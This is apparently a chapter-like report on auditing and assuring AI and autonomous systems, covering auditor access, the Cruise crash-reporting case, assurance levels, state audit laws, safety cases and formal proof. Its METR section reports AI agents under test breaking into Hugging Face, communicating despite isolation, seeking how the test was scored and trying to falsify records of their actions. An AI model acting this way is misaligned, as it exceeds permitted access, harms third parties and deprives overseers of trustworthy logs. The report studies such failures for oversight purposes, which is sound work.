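A developer's own team has the best access and the least independence. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a five-stage procedure for internal audits, in which the team sets the scope, maps who is involved, collects the documents, tests the system and then weighs the results against the risks before release. An internal team can act early, and it can trace a fault to its cause, as Waymo's engineers did when they linked the school bus violations to one software release. But the company decides what happens to the findings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers did most evaluations of proprietary and unreleased AI systems at the time, and disclosed the methods and results selectively.

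An outside auditor hired by a company has a reputation to protect, but the company pays the bill, agrees to the scope and can hire someone else next year. The contract determines what the auditor can see. Such an auditor can still produce damaging findings, as a law firm did in 2024 when it documented what managers at Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, knew about a crash.

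A regulator doesn't need the company's fees, and it can demand records and punish a company that withholds them. In some sectors it can also refuse to approve a system before release. But it often depends on others to tell it that something is wrong. For example, NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a television station aired a video of a violation.

Outsiders who work without the developer's permission can publish what they like, but they can examine only what they have access to. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training data sets, which they could inspect because the data were open. The Michigan researchers who evaluated Epic's sepsis model used their own hospital's records, and Austin's school district used its own cameras. Few outsiders have records that good. Outsiders may also risk being sued, so *Frontier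 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for good-faith safety research.

### What each level of access can support

With black-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, auditors can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and internal states and retrain the model. The third category, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and uses the system. The table splits that category in two because auditors learn different things from logs than from people.

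| Access | A claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system gave a dangerous answer to this request | Whether it fails on requests that nobody tried |
| Internal states and weights | Retraining the model on harmful examples did not bring out the dangerous ability | Whether the developer uses this version in service |
| Training data and logs | The test questions were not in the training data | Why the developer made its choices |
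| Staff and incident records | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Whether it did so in cases that the auditor did not examine |

Like other tests, queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot prove that a system has no failures. They are also poor at finding failures with an unusual trigger, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. A developer that knows the auditor's questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the final output cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if someone later gets around the filter.

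An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input does the most damage, as Bindra did with PGD, instead of searching by trial and error. Most certificates also require the weights, except those based on randomized smoothing. Auditors can also retrain a model to look for abilities its developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training.

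Internal states can also provide evidence that a model doesn't do something. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Using only queries, the auditor can only collect examples in which it did not, but an auditor who can see the internal states can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If every classifier the auditor trains fails, the chatbot probably isn't using that information, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might have succeeded.

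Not everyone agrees that audits need this much access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum, because it carries fewer risks than deeper access and its results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The results reflect this only if the auditor queries the same version, with the same settings and filters, that customers use. Companies have also resisted deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

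Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a stolen model can ruin its owner's business and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards. The developer can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return only the results, so the auditor never receives the weights. It can host auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear plants host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It can also have them sign confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors already sign. Under the first safeguard, some results, such as the products of weights and internal values, could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights. But employees already see all this material, and competitors regularly try to recruit them, so an auditor bound by contract may well pose less risk than an employee.

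### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

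Cruise's staff discovered this within hours, according to Luu's notes summarising the law firm's 200-page report. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer wrote in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the collision. A 45-second video showing the dragging was in the channel by 6:28, and more than 100 employees, including senior managers, knew about it that morning.

The managers planned to play this video to officials and let it "speak for itself". They met NHTSA at 10:30 a.m., and California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the highway patrol at 11:30 a.m. In both meetings, a poor internet connection apparently interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. At 3:30 p.m. the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it.

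Cruise's written reports had the same gap. The company sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., but the crash report it filed an hour later left out the dragging, even though the rules required a description of events after the crash. Ten days after the crash, a paralegal filed a second report with the same omission, because nobody had given the paralegal the facts. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. An auditor who received only the company's written account could not have found it.

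The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked details. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, fined the company $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000. Federal prosecutors added a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise met their conditions. The penalties total about $2.1 million, probably much less than the suspension cost Cruise.

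According to SFist (2024), state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the fullest public account of who knew what is the one Cruise and GM paid for. Their law firm, Quinn Emanuel, examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators, and it left engineers to assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024) points out that both Cruise and GM were Quinn Emanuel's clients, and that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

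Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that Cruise's approach reflected "a basic misunderstanding" of what regulators need to know (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, but intent is much more serious than misunderstanding. Prosecutors counted the published review in Cruise's favour when they settled the case. A company in legal trouble can therefore have a reason to pay for a candid review, while a company that wants to launch a product usually does not.

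### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a language model that works on a computer by itself. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

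METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small, obvious experiments of this kind in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. It found no large-scale falsification but could not rule out that some agents had succeeded. Investigators therefore cannot assume that the logs of such incidents are accurate, even if the company gives them everything it has.

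METR had unusually deep access. It received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and it questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR described the gaps in its drafts, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had written them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on that board.

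Six days was far too little time for people to read this material. Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Conflict-of-interest rules written for human auditors do not cover this situation. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

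The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and to a period that ended on 13 July. It excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not query it. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, chooses its own questions when it investigates a crash.

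OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. METR says these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

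METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it doesn't support any claim that OpenAI has fixed the cause. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the remedies address it. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Grading the assurance

Readers of an audit report need a quick way to tell a three-week test from a three-year inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Each level describes an audit's typical duration and depth of access, and what the audit could still miss.

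| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal states, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
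| 3, high | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very little, even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

At level 1, auditors largely rely on the company's own account of what they cannot see. At level 2, they repeat a sample of its internal evaluations and check that the model they are testing is the one in service. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and they consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. They also want every finding to expire automatically once its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major update.

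METR's investigation doesn't fit the scale neatly because it was shorter than a typical level 1 audit, but its access to raw records and staff was closer to level 2. A single grade can leave out such differences, so a report should still describe the auditors' access in detail. Several of the proposal's listed authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR itself, and these organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to ask people outside the field whether the levels are strict enough, though it is not an argument against the levels themselves.

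### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Cooley, 2026). They must hire an independent auditor every year and, according to the bill's Senate sponsors, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

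The audit covers compliance with the act, which is narrower than safety. The act requires each developer to write and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a framework requires a week of testing before each release, an auditor can confirm that the developer did the testing but may never assess whether a week is enough. The penalties are also modest, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

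California's governor has signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reports. One covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. A registry does not by itself require developers to hire an auditor. Before it was enacted, the registry bill contained provisions to bar auditors from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing and to let a state agency investigate auditors and remove them from the registry, according to CalMatters.

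### Who pays, and by what standard

The Illinois act leaves developers to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who gives a client a failing result risks losing next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose financial ties with their auditors, and they want a waiting period before people move between the two. They also call for standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot choose an auditor for being lenient. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, but Brundage and colleagues have not settled who. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, but it would need enough expertise to choose good ones.

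An auditor's independence is of limited use without an agreed standard to audit against. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024, and two years later Brundage and colleagues still described standards for outside assessments as at an early stage. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same model, apply different pass criteria and reach opposite conclusions, and the more lenient one would probably attract more clients. Illinois lawmakers amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, an AI developer, according to the local station Rewind 93.5.

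In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board holds the auditors of American listed companies to common standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They warn that audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise. A standard written too early might encourage this by fixing the tests while the models keep changing.

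## Combining proofs, tests and field data, and when a proof is enough

An auditor with good access may have a certificate for one network, the results of 40 stress tests and six months of logs. None of these alone shows that the system is safe, so someone has to combine them into one argument. An assurance case does this by linking claims to evidence, and each link depends on assumptions that the author should write down. For example, the altitude adviser's certificate supports the claim that its recommendations are safe, but only if the crew has entered the right weight.

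Neogi (2024) of NASA, in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, says engineers have to show that the component meets its specification, that their assumptions about its environment are true, and that the two together produce the safety property they want. A certificate helps only with the first of these. Neogi adds that engineers should check their assumptions about the environment during operation as well as at design time.

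Many engineers who write safety cases draw on two documents. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It takes a learned component through six stages, from its role in the system's safety to its deployment, with a template argument for each. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle or machine. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass threshold, such as a maximum crash rate.

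### An argument for a runway-alignment system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the FAA, works through such an argument. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, imagined a system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A flight management computer combines the three pairs of estimates and steers through the autopilot. Wrong steering could be catastrophic, so the study assumes design assurance level A.

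The argument must establish three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. The table summarises them for the runway system.

| Property | Claim | Evidence that would support it | An assumption underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements capture what people want from the system | Reviews of the requirements and training data against the expected operating conditions | The engineers have foreseen those conditions |
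| Correctness | The implementation meets the requirements | Tests on data the developers never used, proofs of robustness, checks on the aircraft's computer | Images get the same preprocessing in flight as in the tests |
| Innocuity | Anything the requirements didn't ask for does no unacceptable harm | A hazard analysis, with a countermeasure for every failure it identifies | The flight management computer carries out its share of the countermeasures |

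Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot trace the network's parts to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list every way the network's behaviour could contribute to a hazard, and require a countermeasure for each. The list includes the wrong answers that every network occasionally gives on ordinary images. A network can't detect such a mistake itself, so the flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

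Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find. As written, the rule has no effect if two networks make the same mistake, and they might well do so. The study uses a small public network trained on about 179,000 flight-simulator images. Its squared error is four to six times as high at night as in other conditions, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. The study also doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasted one second, an aircraft rolling at 40 metres a second would cover 400 metres before the announcement.

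The study's published requirements also have a gap. They require the system to report the aircraft's angle but not its distance from the centre line, and they set no accuracy for either. A system that reported the angle perfectly while the aircraft rolled along the edge of the runway would meet them. A review for the Intent claim should catch this. Paul and colleagues present the structure of an argument but have not yet supplied the evidence. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions complete, and they leave open how to assign a failure probability to a network.

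### Confirmation bias

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the author starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson has long made this criticism, and the Nimrod safety case is an extreme example. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A British inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

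Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Another is to include "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, in the argument. The author must answer each one or leave it visibly unanswered. Paul and colleagues mention researchers who have used defeaters in such arguments for three learned systems. For the runway system, one defeater might be that all three networks fail together at night. The engineers could answer it with night tests using all three cameras, or restrict the system to daylight. Defeaters work only if someone thinks of them, and an author who wants approval may think mainly of ones that are easy to answer, so outsiders should write some of them.

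### What a proof leaves over

Some assumptions matter much more than others, and a short calculation can show how much. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as one landing. If a flawless proof rules out failure whenever its assumptions hold, failures can happen only when they don't:

P(failure) = P(assumptions fail) × P(failure | assumptions fail).

Suppose a proof's assumptions fail to hold on 1 demand in 10,000, and the system fails on a tenth of those demands. The failure rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per demand. A better verifier cannot lower this rate, because the proof already rules out failures when its assumptions hold. *Safe AI* (2022) applies similar reasoning to a perception unit. It combines the probability that the unit is faulty with the probability that such a fault makes the whole system fail, assuming nothing else can cause a failure.

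Each kind of evidence supports a different part of the formula. Field data can show how often the assumptions fail, stress tests can show what happens when they do, and the proof covers the demands on which they hold. Combining the three can greatly reduce the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 demands without a violated assumption show with 95% confidence that violations occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Thirty stress tests without a failure show, with the same confidence, that fewer than a tenth of violations end in failure. Together they support a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ with at least 90% confidence. Without the proof, supporting that rate with 90% confidence would require about 230,000 demands without a failure.

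The saving depends on stress tests that resemble the violations that occur in service and on an accurate count of those violations from the logs, and both are easy to get wrong. Engineers can count only violations that they have defined and can detect. A wrong weight looks like any other in the altitude adviser's log, so they would have to compare it with an independent source, such as the airline's loading records.

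A runtime monitor can reduce the rate further. If it catches 95% of the violations and always hands over safely, the failure rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, provided the violations it misses are no more likely than the rest to end in failure. If every missed violation ends in failure, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times as high. An auditor should therefore check which violations the monitor misses as well as how many.

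### Pairing a tested channel with a possibly perfect one

Engineers often reduce risk with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code can shut down the reactor, and so can a simple hard-wired backup. Multiplying their failure rates would be the wrong way to estimate how often both fail, because separately built channels often fail on the same demands, as Butler and Finelli pointed out for software.

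Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that multiplication is valid in a different form when one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Perfect here means that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

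P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The multiplication works because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, even if that demand is difficult enough to make A fail. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe by itself and the two share little machinery. The assessors also don't know pA and pB exactly, and evidence against one channel can count against the other. If A fails a test because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, they may have misunderstood it for B too. Littlewood and Rushby cover all such shared causes with a separate probability, C, and assume that the system always fails when one is present. The bound then becomes approximately C + pA × pB. With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², it is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing pB a hundredfold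 would lower the bound only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because C would then account for almost all of it.

A shared cause can make a system and its backup fail together. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not transmit its commands. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the computer that warned the crew discarded the monitor's alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistake in the requirements about how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy, so a proof that each computer met those requirements would not have helped.

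A proof of correctness is evidence that pB, the probability that a channel is imperfect, is low, but it doesn't guarantee perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, though they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Testing is weak evidence for perfection. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection, because a channel with a tiny failure rate could produce the same record.

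They propose a weaker claim, quasi-perfection, meaning that B's failure probability is below some small ε. If pB is now the probability that B misses this standard, the bound becomes ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, ε = 10⁻⁴ gives B about a 99% chance of never failing. With the values of pA and pB used above, however, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, before adding anything for shared causes. Bringing the bound close to 10⁻⁵ would require an ε of around 10⁻⁶.

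A large neural network can serve as channel A, with a simple monitor and fallback as channel B. But if B can act alone, it can also act when it doesn't need to. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, but a car that makes an emergency stop on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash.

### When a proof is enough

Getting from a certificate, P(x, f(x)) for all x in X, to the claim that a hazard will not occur in operation takes several more steps, and each one gives a condition:

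1. The property covers the hazard, so the network cannot cause the hazard while the property holds. The head-on property of ACAS Xu fails this condition, because it applies less than a second before the aircraft meet.
2. The set X contains every input that the system will meet, or a gate, which can be a few lines of ordinary code, rejects all other inputs and hands over to something safe.
3. The function f is the one that runs, with the same weights, preprocessing and arithmetic.
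4. If the outputs change later inputs, the proof covers the whole sequence.
5. Someone monitors the remaining assumptions in operation, and the failure rate they leave over is low enough for the claim.
6. The engineers have good reason to trust the verifier, for example because a separate program has checked its proof.

The fourth and fifth conditions are linked because a proof about a sequence needs assumptions about how the vehicle moves. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) obtained guarantees for whole encounters by assuming limits on the aircraft's motion. Relaxing those limits could lead to unsafe encounters, so an operator relying on such a proof would have to check that real aircraft stay within them.

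A certificate that misses one of these conditions is still useful evidence, but other evidence has to support the missing step. Even a certificate that meets all six is enough only for the hazard it covers. For example, a network that never recommends too high an altitude can still recommend one so low that the aircraft wastes fuel.

The table applies four of the six conditions to three systems. The other two conditions are much the same for all three systems. Hashes and replayed test vectors can show that the running network is the one that was verified, and how far the verifier can be trusted depends on the tool.

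| Condition | Altitude adviser | ACAS Xu with a table as fallback | Camera-based pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property covers the hazard | Yes, for a recommendation above the limit | Only as far as the original table is safe | No, because nobody can specify a pedestrian |
| The input set covers operation | Yes, with range checks as a gate | Yes, because the table covers the unproved inputs | No, and no reliable gate exists |
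| The proof includes feedback | Hardly needed, since pilots decide on each climb | No | No |
| Someone monitors the assumptions | Possible, with a check on the typed weight | Possible for sensor errors and aircraft motion | Only for the few that engineers can list |

### A small network, one cell at a time

Collins Aerospace has a method for networks like the altitude adviser, whose few inputs all have known limits. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how engineers divide the input space into cells and use a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each cell. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data in that cell and divide it further. Clavière reports verifying a real avionics function this way. These proofs limit the error at every point in the verified cells, whereas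 testing can support a claim about average error on new data with some level of confidence.

Such a proof requires knowing how the right answer behaves between the calculated points, as an invented example shows. Suppose a trusted but slow calculation gives a maximum altitude of 37,300 feet at 62 tonnes and 37,000 feet at 63 tonnes, with the other inputs fixed. The maximum falls steadily as weight rises, so the right answer in this cell lies between those two values. If the verifier shows that the network's output stays between 36,900 and 37,450 feet, the error can be at most 450 feet. That exceeds the threshold of 300 feet, so the proof fails and the engineers split the cell at 62.5 tonnes, where the right answer is 37,150 feet. For the lighter half, the verifier might show that the output stays between 37,100 and 37,380 feet, which limits the error to 230 feet and completes the proof for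 that half.

The number of cells limits the method. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 intervals makes 3.2 million cells, which take less than four days to process at a tenth of a second each. The runway system's network takes an image of just 8 by 16 pixels, but halving the range of each of those 128 inputs would make more than 10³⁸ cells. Splitting cells only where necessary reduces their number considerably. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) splits the cells of a collision-avoidance network until the network gives the same advisory throughout a cell or the cell reaches a minimum size. The smallest cells are then needed only near the boundaries between advisories.

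The shape of the input set also matters. Engineers usually take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination. If two inputs were total weight and fuel on board, this would include an aircraft with full tanks at its minimum weight, which is impossible. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, points out that counterexamples in such regions are irrelevant to certification and proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. The hull may leave out rare but real flights missing from the data, so the gate has to enforce the same hull.

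*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) argues that engineers could justify networks of this kind up to level A, provided that they also manage the data rigorously and show that the network has no unintended behaviour. Level A is much more demanding than level D, the level of the cruise-altitude function that Collins has worked on with the FAA. Clavière, Liu and Cofer all work for Collins, which has a commercial interest in approval, but the argument holds up well against the six conditions, although the typed weight is still its weakest point.

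### ACAS Xu with a table as fallback

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a fallback for inputs where a proof fails. A verifier compares the networks with the original table of scores, one cell at a time. The system uses the network only in cells where the verifier can prove that all its advisories agree with the table, and uses the stored part of the table everywhere else. Engineers don't need a proof that covers the whole input space, because a failed or unfinished proof makes the system use more memory but doesn't make it less safe.

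If the proof failed for 5% of a 2-gigabyte table, the system would have to store about 100 megabytes, about 40 times the size of the networks. The design is therefore attractive only if the networks closely match the table almost everywhere.

The proof is enough to establish that the networks introduce no new kind of advice, but not that the drone avoids collisions, because that depends on the table and on how a whole encounter develops. Bak and Tran found collisions with the early networks but did not establish whether the table had the same fault. If it did, the hybrid could reproduce those collisions even if every cell were verified. Evidence for the table itself has to come from simulated encounters, flight tests and operational records.

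### A pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector does not meet the first condition, and its size also makes a proof difficult. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That is too pessimistic for very narrow properties, since the 2026 verification competition included the much larger VGGNet-16. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) also lists high-dimensional models as needing further research.

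Engineers can still use a proof elsewhere in the car. A simple safety layer can brake when it measures that something solid is within stopping distance, without having to recognise a pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses designs in which such a layer can override the learned software. The guarantee assumes that the brakes work and that any learned function the safety layer relies on is independent of the function the layer checks. The layer also can't stop the car in time if a child steps out from behind a van closer than the stopping distance.

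Using two learned detectors is harder to justify, because neither is plausibly perfect and the engineers have to show that the detectors fail independently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) attempts this for driverless freight trains. It identifies the pixels that each detector relied on, applies a statistical test for independence, and multiplies the two rates of missed obstacles. The analysis treats detectable common causes separately. But failing to find a dependence is weak evidence that none exists, especially for rare errors. Two detectors that rely on different pixels can also still both miss a person in dark clothing.

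The claim that a car detects pedestrians well enough therefore has to rest mainly on stress tests and field data. A proof can show that the safety layer reduces the consequences of a missed pedestrian, and auditors can then use the arithmetic of assumptions to work out how good the detector still has to be.

### Proof for the most capable systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proof to far more capable systems than any of these. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

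Advocates of formal proof argue that testing is not enough, because a very capable system will meet situations that nobody tested, may behave differently when it detects a test, and could do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Operators can't rely on field data either, because they would have to wait for the disaster they need to prevent. Engineers wouldn't have to understand the inside of a huge network, since an AI could propose a plan or a small control program for a verifier to check before anyone uses it. AI systems could also help to write the models and search for the proofs, while a small, trusted program checks the result.

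Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that strong guarantees apply to mathematical descriptions and not to the physical world. To prove that an AI will never help design a dangerous DNA sequence, for example, engineers would need a model of the human body good enough to predict which sequences are dangerous. Dickson also argues that confirming that a deployed machine matches the verified one would require continual physical inspections.

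Defenders of the approach partly answer this by pointing out that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen if it allows for everything that could happen, and that the operator can monitor its predictions and switch to a fallback when they fail. But if the model allows for too much, the verifier can't prove anything, as happens when the ball of allowed changes around an image is too large. Monitoring also helps only if a safe fallback exists and there is time to reach it. A drone can often turn away in time, but an operator can't take back a dangerous recipe after a chatbot has given it out.

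The disagreement is narrower for tasks with well-understood physics. VerSAILLE, the method that turns equations of motion into limits for a neural network, already combines a world model, a specification and a verifier on a small scale. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme originally led by Dalrymple that aimed to develop the approach for specific domains such as energy networks. Dickson's objection is much stronger for open-ended assistants. The chance that the world model is wrong belongs in the assumption term of the formula, and nobody has a credible way to estimate that chance.

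The tools available in 2026 are far from what the proposal needs for such assistants. Closed-loop verifiers still cannot handle even a short spacecraft docking. The system in the runway-alignment study has only one task on one runway, yet Paul and colleagues could not prove that they had listed all of its failure conditions. A world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover much more.

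## How regulators decide what evidence is enough

A company that considers its evidence sufficient still has to persuade an authority, before release or after something goes wrong. Aviation has written rules for when a mathematical proof can replace a test, but they were written for conventional software, and regulators are still working out how to treat neural networks. Authorities for cars, medical devices and general-purpose AI rely on tests, audits and field data, and proof plays little part in their decisions.

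### When a proof can replace a test

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-279A* (DO-333, 2011) explains how a company can use formal proof to meet aviation's software standard. Under the standard's 1992 edition, a company could offer a proof only as an alternative method and had to persuade the regulator to accept it. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) reports that Airbus did this for the A380, apparently with some difficulty.

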